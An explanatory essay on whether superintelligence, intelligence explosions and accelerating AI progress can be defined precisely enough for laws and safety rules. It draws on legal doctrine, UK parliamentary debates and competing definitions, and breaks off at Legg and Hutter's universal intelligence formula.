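# Can superintelligence, intelligence explosion and accelerating AI progress be defined precisely enough to govern?

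## The terms and what a definition is asked to do

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. Both ideas go back to a short passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided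 it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The passage contains a definition and a prediction. The definition fixes what "ultraintelligent machine" means, so it can be useful or useless but hardly false. The prediction is a claim about the world. Good's wording makes the two look closer than they are, because the definition includes machine design. Any machine that meets the definition designs machines better than any human does, so that step of the argument needs no separate support. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the rest of the argument. If humans built the machine, and the machine is better than humans at building machines, then it can build one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and if each machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

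This reasoning does not specify how large each step is or how long it takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. One can therefore accept Good's definition and still reject his prediction of an explosion. Good also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but researchers still quote his definition in 2026.

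### The basic terms

Later writers divided Good's idea into levels of machine intelligence. Chalmers distinguishes AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In current usage, the lowest level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches human ability across most intellectual work. AGI is also loosely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, notes that the definition in the founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means.

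AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, while accelerating progress concerns the rate of improvement. It means that AI improves by more in each period than in the one before, but whether a trend qualifies can depend on whether improvement is measured in absolute or percentage terms. A quantity that doubles every year gains more each year in absolute terms, while its percentage growth stays the same, so one analyst can correctly call the trend accelerating and another can correctly call it steady.

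Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances which would otherwise take years into months or less. A surge caused only by investors buying more chips would not qualify, however steep. Other definitions differ enough that two people who both expect an intelligence explosion may expect very different things. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a property of certain equations. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in the real world. Chalmers, by contrast, allowed decades for AI to go from just above human level to superintelligence.

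A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, measured in the years of earlier progress it equals. If test scores had risen by two points a year and a new system added twenty points at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. One invention could cause a discontinuity without any feedback loop, and an intelligence explosion could produce a smooth curve that bends upwards with no jumps.

In automated AI research, AI systems do research and engineering on AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments and proposing what to try next. This is already under way. When the resulting systems in turn help build better ones, the process is recursive self-improvement. Ord uses that phrase very broadly, whether humans do almost all the work or none of it, and even if the gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues note that some definitions are loose enough to cover almost any technology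 in human history, whereas Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, reserve the phrase for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls recursive self-improvement the mechanism, an intelligence explosion the process it may drive, and a "singularity" the hypothesised end state. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the research, cautions that even demonstrated gains over a few generations of systems do not imply sustained acceleration. A company that has automated much of its research has shown that it has the mechanism, but that alone does not demonstrate an intelligence explosion.

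### Concept, measure, threshold, trigger

Arguments over these terms often confuse four things that are distinct in a speed limit: the concept, the measure, the threshold and the trigger. The concept is how fast a car is moving. The measure is kilometres per hour, along with the instrument that reads it. The threshold is 50. The trigger is the condition in the traffic code that anyone who drives faster than 50 on that street owes a fine.

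People can dispute any one of these without disputing the others. A town that lowers its speed limit to 30 has changed the threshold, and residents may object without doubting that speed exists or that radar guns work. A driver who tells a court that the camera was badly calibrated is disputing the measurement. Hardly anyone in court disputes what motion is, because physicists and engineers settled how to measure it long before traffic laws relied on it.

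In AI, thresholds are often set before there is a unit to measure them in. Chalmers's mouse is a threshold of this kind. It presupposes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and Chalmers acknowledges that the higher grades of AI do not make sense without this assumption. "Years into months or less", from Chan and colleagues, sounds more numerical, but it is unclear what the years measure. Applying it requires knowing how long the same advances would have taken without the AI systems' contribution, and no instrument measures that. In their supplementary material, they call it frustrating that nobody knows how a single figure for software quality should weigh gains in efficiency against new capabilities. Modellers often avoid the difficulty by using computational efficiency as a proxy for intelligence. Ord objects that they are then describing an "efficiency explosion".

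AGI, by contrast, has too many measures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes one approach that looks at economically useful tasks. Another uses a psychological theory of human cognition to divide general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and adapts existing psychometric tests to each. A system could plausibly pass by one standard and fail by the other. The resulting dispute would be about which measure to use, even though it would seem to be about the system.

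A clear measure does not guarantee a good rule. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that as chips improved, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries. The review calls this governance misspecification, which happens when the terms of a rule gradually stop matching its purpose. Operations per second were well understood, but the measure was not reliably linked to the military concern behind the rule, and a more exact count would not have fixed that.

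### Why the question became practical

For most of the time since 1965, the vagueness of these terms mattered little. Machines fell short of people at nearly everything, so nobody had to settle what "far surpass" meant to see that no ultraintelligent machine had been built by 2000. Vagueness matters when a system is near the boundary. A system that beats every expert in some fields of science but cannot reliably handle physical objects is harder to classify than a 1990s chess computer was.

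In 2026 the boundary began to matter in law and politics. In September legislators announced bills to ban superintelligence in the United States (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026) and in the United Kingdom, where the government declined its support (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The same month, Chan and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reported that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They urge governments to obtain visibility into the automation of AI research, develop ways of steering and constraining an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They also propose that companies report data that would help detect an explosion's onset. In an endnote to "onset", they say that precisely operationalising an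 intelligence explosion, which means specifying the observation or test that decides whether the term applies, "is tricky and remains an area for future work". There is therefore no agreed test yet for the event that governments are being advised to watch for.

### The jobs

How much that gap matters depends on what the definition is for. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, considers whether people want a definition in order to build AI, study it or regulate it, rather than looking for a universally best one. For superintelligence and intelligence explosions, it is useful to divide these purposes further. A definition may have to support a criminal ban, trigger a safety duty or an early warning, or determine whether a forecast came true.

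A criminal ban places the heaviest demands on a definition. The American bill provides for up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Fortune. With penalties that severe, developers need to be able to tell beforehand whether their work is illegal, and a prosecutor then has to prove that it was. Timing makes this harder than it is for most offences. If the crime is developing a superintelligent system, a test that works only on the finished system gives its result too late to prevent the crime. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* also points out that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so a judge may understand a word differently than specialists do.

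A safety duty is an obligation to test, report or tighten security once a system passes some threshold. If the definition wrongly catches a company, the company loses only time and money, so drafters can set the threshold low and accept that it will catch some harmless systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rulebook, takes this approach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the policy treats the ability to do AI research autonomously as a threshold that warrants stronger safeguards. Chan and colleagues think reporting and auditing requirements are most warranted for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed "some meaningful threshold" of it, but they leave policymakers to find that threshold. A definition used for a safety duty still needs a test that a company can run repeatedly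 during development and that an outsider can check.

Even a perfect definition of an intelligence explosion would be of limited use for early warning, because by the time anyone can show that several years of progress have happened in a few months, the warning is late. Chan and colleagues warn that the window for action may close once an explosion begins. Early warning needs indicators that change beforehand, and they suggest the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvements in algorithmic efficiency. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to track indicators like these. It places the onset of self-amplifying improvement at the point where a small gain in AI research ability yields enough extra research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, and it denies that this point corresponds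 to any particular level of intelligence. If that is right, a warning system that only tracks whether AI has reached superintelligence could miss the start of an explosion. Early-warning indicators can be rough, and occasional false alarms are tolerable, but officials will ignore an indicator that produces them too often.

A definition used to settle a forecast must lead strangers to the same verdict on a fixed date. It can be as arbitrary as a score on one named test, even a test that is a poor measure of danger, as long as both sides accept it in advance. Without such a definition, a forecaster who says 2030 and another who says 2045 may expect the same future but apply the term to different moments in it. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave participants set definitions when the key terms first came up. The participants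 still disagreed about whether recursive improvement and intelligence explosions are possible and when they might come, which suggests that at least part of the disagreement is about the world and would remain even if everyone agreed on the vocabulary.

A definition that suits one of these purposes does not easily suit another. A named test that settles a bet would make poor criminal law, because a developer could build an equally dangerous system that scored one point under the limit. It may be sensible for a government to monitor the share of research that AI performs, but a criminal law that used this share to define an offense would cover the ordinary practice of every leading AI company.

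## Does governing something require defining it precisely?

The demand that governments define superintelligence precisely before they govern it combines at least five separate claims.

1. A rule must pick out the thing it applies to.
2. People must be able to tell beforehand whether they are about to break it.
3. A vague term invites evasion by companies and arbitrary enforcement by officials.
4. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it quickly, nobody will have time to settle the meaning of the terms afterwards.
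5. People who use a term in different senses cannot compare their forecasts or their evidence.

If all these claims are true, rules about superintelligence or an intelligence explosion should wait until someone can define the terms exactly. But some of the claims are much stronger than others, and the one about evasion supports both sides.

### Picking out the object

Lawyers call the range of things a regulation covers its material scope. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) used European and American law to derive six requirements for the terms that set this scope, and checked existing definitions of AI against them.

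| Requirement | What it means | Legal origin | Do existing definitions of AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality | No: game-playing programs count as AI |
| Not under-inclusive | Takes in every case that needs regulation | Effectiveness | No: some cover only systems that achieve their goals, and so miss a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians |
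| Precise | Gives a clear yes or no in a particular case | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine | No: many rely on human intelligence, which has no agreed definition |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can in principle apply it | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine | Debatable: "intelligence" seems clearer than it is |
| Practicable | Applying it takes little effort and only information that is usually available | Good legislative practice | Debatable: courts could not run a Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, in every case |
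| Flexible | Survives technical progress | Good legislative practice | Yes: some are decades old |

Schuett concedes that the list is probably incomplete and the verdicts subjective. He concludes that legislators should stop using "AI" to set a law's scope and instead name the sources of risk, such as a technical method, an application like facial recognition, or a capability. He doubts that anyone can write a workable legal definition of AGI, and suggests regulating abilities that might lead to it. One of these is recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Like the definitions of AI he criticizes, this one is too broad. It covers a chess program that learns by playing against itself, even though nobody needs protection from such a program.

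Governments can make policy about something without defining it precisely, because the precision comes in the specific rules. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's review of the field's vocabulary, gives the examples of "the environment" and "energy". People dispute the boundaries of both, yet environmental policy and energy policy are meaningful categories. An environment ministry can fine a factory owner for discharging more than a stated amount of a named chemical without having to define the environment. Similarly, Maas thinks that terms like AGI and superintelligence let the public debate the goals that AI companies profess, but make it harder to write obligations for specific actors without covering too much or too little.

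The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more general reason to doubt that complete precision is possible. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a toy car with an electric motor may or may not be. Hart called this feature of language open texture. He argued that better drafting cannot remove it, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. Every general term therefore has a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. "Superintelligence" is no worse than "vehicle" in principle, but it is harder to apply in practice because there is no agreed example of it. A judge deciding whether the toy is a vehicle can ask how closely it resembles a car, which everyone agrees is one.

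*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* takes the opposing case further. It is a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. The page compares intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. Humans made fire before they could explain combustion, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can likewise build intelligent machines before they can define intelligence. They suggest treating "intelligence" as a label for something real that nobody yet understands well. As evidence that the label refers to something, they note that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none.

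This is a good answer to anyone who infers that superintelligence is harmless because nobody can define it. It proves less about rules, because the people who enforce them need to know what to look for. For centuries before chemists explained fire, towns regulated it through things anyone could see, such as thatched roofs and open hearths. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) sets a similar standard for AI law: each element of a legal definition should correspond to something observable or documentable, so that authorities can check compliance objectively.

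A rule can therefore work without a theory of what it governs if it is based on an observable feature. The difficulty is choosing the feature. Townspeople could choose thatch because they had often seen fire spread from one thatched roof to another, but nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so choosing which feature of AI to regulate still requires theory.

### Fair warning

Fair warning matters most where the penalty is prison. The US Constitution requires fair warning, and under the void-for-vagueness doctrine courts can strike down laws that don't give it. In 1926 the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that made state contractors pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the locality. In a passage Schuett quotes, the Court objected to laws so vague that people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess" at their meaning.

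According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), the doctrine requires a criminal law to be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and to give police, prosecutors and juries at least minimal guidelines. The Supreme Court considers the second requirement more important. It demands more precision of criminal laws than of civil ones because the consequences are more severe. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* traces the current framework to *Hoffman Estates* (1982), in which the Court called for stricter review of criminal laws and of laws that threaten constitutional rights. It allowed more latitude to civil laws, economic regulations and laws that require proof of the defendant's state of mind.

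The Congressional Research Service describes a drug case that resembles the problem with superintelligence. A law prohibited distributing substances "substantially similar" to controlled drugs. A court found it too vague to apply to defendants in a case where scientists disagreed about whether the substance was chemically analogous to a banned one. A trial for building superintelligence could easily go the same way, with expert witnesses disagreeing about whether the system qualifies. Prosecutors could not save a vague ban by pointing to a hypothetical machine that would meet anyone's definition. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered earlier offences involving "a serious potential risk" of injury, even though some offences might clearly have qualified.

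Negligence law, however, works without a precise definition of carelessness. Drivers must take reasonable care, and some go to prison for failing to, although no statute lists every careless act. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), defendants charged under the main American antitrust law complained to the U.S. Supreme Court that their guilt depended on a matter of degree about which honest people could differ. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. The Court still accepts this. In a passage from *Johnson* quoted in Syfert's *Nash v. United States* (1913), a page that collects later citations of the case, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct".

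The comparison with negligence is weaker for unfinished AI systems because negligence is judged on "real-world conduct." Part of the problem in *Johnson* was that judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime and estimate its risk. A jury in a careless-driving case knows what the driver did and what happened next, and most jurors have driven a car or crossed a road. But a jury asked whether an unfinished AI system would have far exceeded human ability has to imagine the finished system, as does a developer deciding whether to start building it. Maas reports a proposed criterion that addresses this problem: a definition should let people assess whether a model falls under it before deployment, and ideally before development.

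Schuett gives two replies to the claim that courts can cope with imprecise words. First, vagueness is a matter of degree, and he considers "AI" very vague. Second, leaving the term to judges doesn't solve the problem, because they would have to develop distinctions that meet the same six requirements. He acknowledges that judges may be better at this than legislators, and that lawyers trained in common-law countries are more comfortable leaving it to judges than he is.

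It is hard to predict how strictly an American court would review a ban on superintelligence for vagueness. McCarl (2014) observes that courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulations, even those that carry criminal penalties. A ban that affects a few large companies with their own lawyers looks more like antitrust law than a rule against loitering. But if a court decided that publishing a model's code was protected speech, it would review the ban more strictly.

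Legislators can also reduce the problem by requiring proof of intent. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a requirement may cure a vague statute, since someone who should have known that an act was unlawful cannot claim to have had no notice. The campaign group ControlAI appears to have taken this approach. According to Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones listed "banning deliberate superintelligence development" among the group's proposals on 29 January 2026. He also said that superintelligence is the explicit goal of major AI companies, and a company that has announced that goal could hardly claim it had no notice. But a company could rename its goal, and one that reached superintelligence by accident would have committed no offence. The word "deliberate" also doesn't specify what the company must have intended to build.

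### Evasion and arbitrary enforcement

Vague laws can be enforced arbitrarily. One law that American courts found too vague defined loitering as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose", which left the police to decide whether someone had a purpose. An official free to decide which company's model counts as superintelligent would have similar power, with far more money at stake, and could use it to favour one competitor over another.

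The claim about evasion is weaker, because exact terms invite evasion too. A company that knows exactly where a limit lies can work right up to it, whereas uncertainty may have kept it well away. Maas gives an example from the 1960s, when the Outer Space Treaty prohibited placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit" and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. The loophole was usable because the treaty's wording was clear. Critics of early definitions expect the same from AI companies, which could design their systems to fall just below whatever quantity a law names.

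The legal economist Louis Kaplow offers a partial reply. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguished two kinds of law by when their content is decided. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule because the legislature has decided in advance what is too fast, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards. Kaplow insisted that when a law's content is decided is separate from how detailed the law is, and he repeated the distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). Rules seem to have more loopholes than standards partly because people compare a crude rule with a judge who considers everything. A legislature willing to do the work could put everything the judge would consider into the rule. On this view, the problem with "in orbit" was that it was crude, not that its content was settled in advance.

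Legislators can also prohibit evasion. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. The Supreme Court sees nothing unfair in requiring anyone who deliberately goes close to a legal line to take the risk of crossing it.

Both remedies require lawmakers to understand what the line is for. The $10,000 limit exists to expose large movements of cash, so a court can recognise a deposit that defeats that purpose. For AI, lawmakers writing a detailed rule would have to anticipate other ways developers might reach dangerous capabilities, and lawmakers writing a clause against evasion would have to define what counts as reaching them. The clause would therefore still depend on the underlying concept, though the concept might be easier to apply because a judge would be considering a particular design and the developer's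 reasons for choosing it.

### Leaving the meaning until later

Kaplow's theory also helps assess the claim that a fast transition leaves no time to settle meanings afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because someone has to decide their content in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it. Deciding the content in advance therefore saves work when a situation arises thousands of times a year, while waiting for a case saves work when the situation is rare and each case is different.

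Very few companies could build superintelligence and it may happen only once, so on cost alone Kaplow's analysis seems to favour a standard over a precise rule. But a standard leaves the details to be settled in a later case. If a system became uncontrollable within months of crossing the line, a judgment two years later would come too late to help. The argument for defining the line precisely in advance therefore depends on a prediction about how fast the transition will be. If it took decades, as Chalmers allowed, legislators could amend the law several times along the way.

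A precise definition adopted early can go out of date, as the American export limits on computers did. Maas connects this risk to the Collingridge dilemma, in which lawmakers cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is new and find it hard to change course once the effects are clear.

Supporters of early action in the House of Lords often cite the 14-day rule on embryo research as a counterexample, because it set an exact limit well before anyone could exceed it. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into human embryology. Her committee proposed that researchers should not keep human embryos alive beyond 14 days. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, citing a point made by Baroness Harding, told the House in January 2026 that when the committee made its proposal, scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days.

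The embryo limit is strong evidence that lawmakers can make a rule without first settling the deep question, because it works without a definition of when a person's life begins. It is weaker support for defining superintelligence early. Embryologists could already count days, and embryos develop on a regular enough schedule for the count to indicate their stage. AI has no comparable measure that everyone trusts. A legislature that expects a fast transition has reason to settle something in advance, but it could settle who will decide and by what procedure, rather than what the word means.

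### Comparing forecasts and evidence

A House of Lords exchange on 3 February 2026 shows the confusion that can arise when people do not share a vocabulary. According to Hansard, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence that "can surpass human capabilities". Lord Leong, answering for the government, said there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence and that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was expected over the next couple of years. Lord Ranger of Northwood later said that most experts predicted "artificial general intelligence—the singularity" between 2040 and 2045, if at all.

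The dates differ by at least a decade, but the three speakers may not have been disagreeing. AI that exceeds human capabilities in some sense, AGI, and a singularity are different things, and Ranger treated AGI and a singularity as the same. A listener could not tell from the exchange whether Leong's experts and Ranger's expected different futures.

Definitions also affect evidence that seems purely factual. Maas cites research by Murdick and others which found that how analysts define "AI" research changes which metrics they use, and so which country appears to be ahead. He also cites a finding that policymakers tend to prefer definitions based on human-like performance, while AI researchers tend to prefer ones based on technical function. A minister and a scientist can therefore read the same report and come away with different ideas of what it is about.

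Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that a rough label is enough for inquiry, and the history of science supports this. People studied heat and disease productively for a long time under names that covered several different things. But researchers may need a more precise label to compare results.

The claim about comparison is therefore sound, but it only supports agreed tests for particular questions. It gives no reason to delay a law, since legislators often act while experts disagree about dates. The interviews with AI researchers also suggest that shared terms would not end the disagreement.

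### Ministers without a definition

The British government has said several times that the meaning of superintelligence is unsettled. In a written answer in December 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra referred to "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence, but said the government must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A Commons answer two weeks earlier, also on Parallel Parliament, contained the same sentence.

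On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt asked Lloyd what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. According to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she began by saying that superintelligence was the subject of "ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". She then described the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Lord Clement-Jones asked why the government had not produced the binding regulation it had promised for companies developing the most powerful models. Lloyd replied, without mentioning definitions, that existing regulators already covered most AI systems and that ministers do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions. She announced no new rules in her first answer, but she never argued that the lack of an agreed definition prevented a law.

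Three days later, in the debate of 29 January on a proposed international moratorium, Lord Tarassenko supplied one by recommending a scale from Google DeepMind. It has five levels, from "emerging" AI, comparable to an unskilled person, to "superhuman" AI, which outperforms all humans. It also separates narrow systems from general ones. On this scale AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already superhuman in its narrow field, while Tarassenko put general AI at the lowest level. In her closing speech Lloyd said he had "brought precision to the definitions". In the same sentence she said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years, and she again declined to speculate on legislation.

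The definition did not settle the debate among the other speakers either. Tarassenko himself opposed a moratorium because he thought it would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones expected the United States to stand in the way, and Lord Markham feared that North Korea would carry on regardless. These objections would be just as strong if every member of the House used the same definition. The speakers who wanted a moratorium agreed on it despite using different definitions. Lord Strasburger spoke of AI "far superior to the best human brains", Clement-Jones of AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains, and Baroness Foster of systems "capable of outsmarting experts".

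Meanwhile the government was acting in areas where it offered no definition. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan answered a question about how his department defines AI "loss of control". His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contained no definition, but it described research on the problem and a consortium distributing up to £27 million for related projects. Later that month, in reply to a question about a common definition of technology, AI and digital "sovereignty", he said there was "no single internationally agreed definition", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Lloyd had told the Lords in January that the government's sovereign AI unit was investing over £500 million.

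These examples show that a government can do a good deal about something it has not defined. But they are all research, testing or investment, and none forces a company to do anything. Tarassenko pointed out that even the AI Security Institute's tests relied on voluntary agreements.

How precisely a government must define something depends on how it will use the definition and how much harm a mistake would do. Lloyd could tell the Lords that the institute was looking at "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", because researchers can work with several meanings at once and drop the ones that prove useless. Tarassenko suggested consulting on whether to make companies open their models for testing. That would require a list of companies or models, but a mistaken entry would do little harm. If the penalty is prison, a court must be able to check whether the work was prohibited without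 having to imagine the finished machine. Proof of intent can make up for some vagueness in the warning the law gives developers, but the court still needs to know what they were forbidden to build.

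## Superintelligence as a comparison with human ability

Most definitions of superintelligence compare a machine with people. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic by an enormous margin, instantly and at almost no cost, but nobody calls it superintelligent because it does nothing else. The comparison has to specify whom the machine must beat, at which tasks, by what margin, and at what cost and speed. Writers on superintelligence differ widely on these four criteria, and most leave at least one unspecified.

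### Filling in the blanks

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He gave no unit for "much smarter" and did not mention cost or speed. "The best human brains" could also mean either a few brilliant all-rounders or the leading specialist in each field. The second standard is far higher, because it combines the best abilities of many different people.

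In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum, an online discussion site, their joint performance must vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, explains this form by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. Each form sets a different margin over human ability, and a machine could meet one without meeting the others.

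Lord Tarassenko recommended a more numerical scale to the House of Lords. It comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) and ranks a system by its percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent in it. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. At the top level, "superhuman", a system outperforms everyone, and a general system at that level counts as artificial superintelligence. The scale sets no minimum margin, so a system that barely beat the best person at each task would qualify.

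A general system has to handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills, but Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks or how many it must master. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead.

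The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published in October 2025. It demands a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but the demand does not define the term. A background paragraph describes companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. A machine could easily outperform every individual engineer and still be unable to do what an aircraft manufacturer does. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defined superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which changes the margin and omits the tasks.

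In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares superintelligence with humans collectively, describing it as "far surpassing human capabilities across all domains, outperforming collective human expertise". The advantage may be in generality, quality, speed or something else. He reserves "full" AGI for a system that does roughly all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level, which no single person can do. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything would therefore be a superintelligence to Morris and colleagues, but only an AGI to Aguirre.

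Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, describe the human side of the comparison in the most detail in *From AGI to ASI*. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology of 2010. In their account, a superintelligence reliably outperforms such groups on virtually all tasks, and does so perhaps ten or more times faster. Without some limit on technology, the experts could match any machine by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

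This definition fills in every blank except cost, but nobody can run the comparison, which would require recruiting 30,000 experts, taking away their modern computers and waiting a decade. Genewein and colleagues accept that their terms are informal. They want to discuss possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, and for that a large gap between the two matters more than an exact boundary.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an actual examination. It requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and uses the approach mentioned earlier of adapting psychometric tests to AI. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability contributes 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's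 GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

An examiner can run these tests, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough. The tests cannot simply be extended to superintelligence, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that educated people commonly have. A perfect score shows that a machine has reached that level, but not how far it has surpassed it.

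| Definition | Compared with whom | Tasks | Margin | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not mentioned |
| Bostrom's speed form | A human mind | Whatever a human mind can do | None needed in quality | Much faster |
| Bostrom's collective form | Any existing cognitive system | Many very general domains | Vast | Not mentioned |
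| Bostrom's quality form | A human mind | Intellectual tasks in general | Much more intelligent in kind | At least as fast |
| Morris and colleagues, top general level | 100% of humans | A wide range of non-physical tasks, share left open | Any | Not mentioned |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI only | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | None: a match is enough | Speed is one of the ten abilities |
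| Future of Life Institute | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" better | Not mentioned |
| Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | All domains | "Far surpassing" | Speed is one way to qualify |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all | Reliably better | Perhaps ten times faster or more |

### A definition without people in it

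The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid the human comparison altogether. An IQ score ranks a person within a population, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argue that this would work badly for machines, whose abilities may differ by many orders of magnitude and change as technology improves. They wanted an absolute measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

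Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

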